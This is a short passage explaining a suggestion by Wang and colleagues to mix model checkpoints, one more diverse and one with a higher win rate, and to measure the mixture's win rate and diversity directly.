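Wang and colleagues suggest that the same approach could combine other checkpoints. In the five-checkpoint example, the developer might mix checkpoint 2, whose outputs are more varied, with checkpoint 4, which wins more often. The developer would need to measure the mixture's win rate and diversity, because neither checkpoint's results would show how the two perform together.
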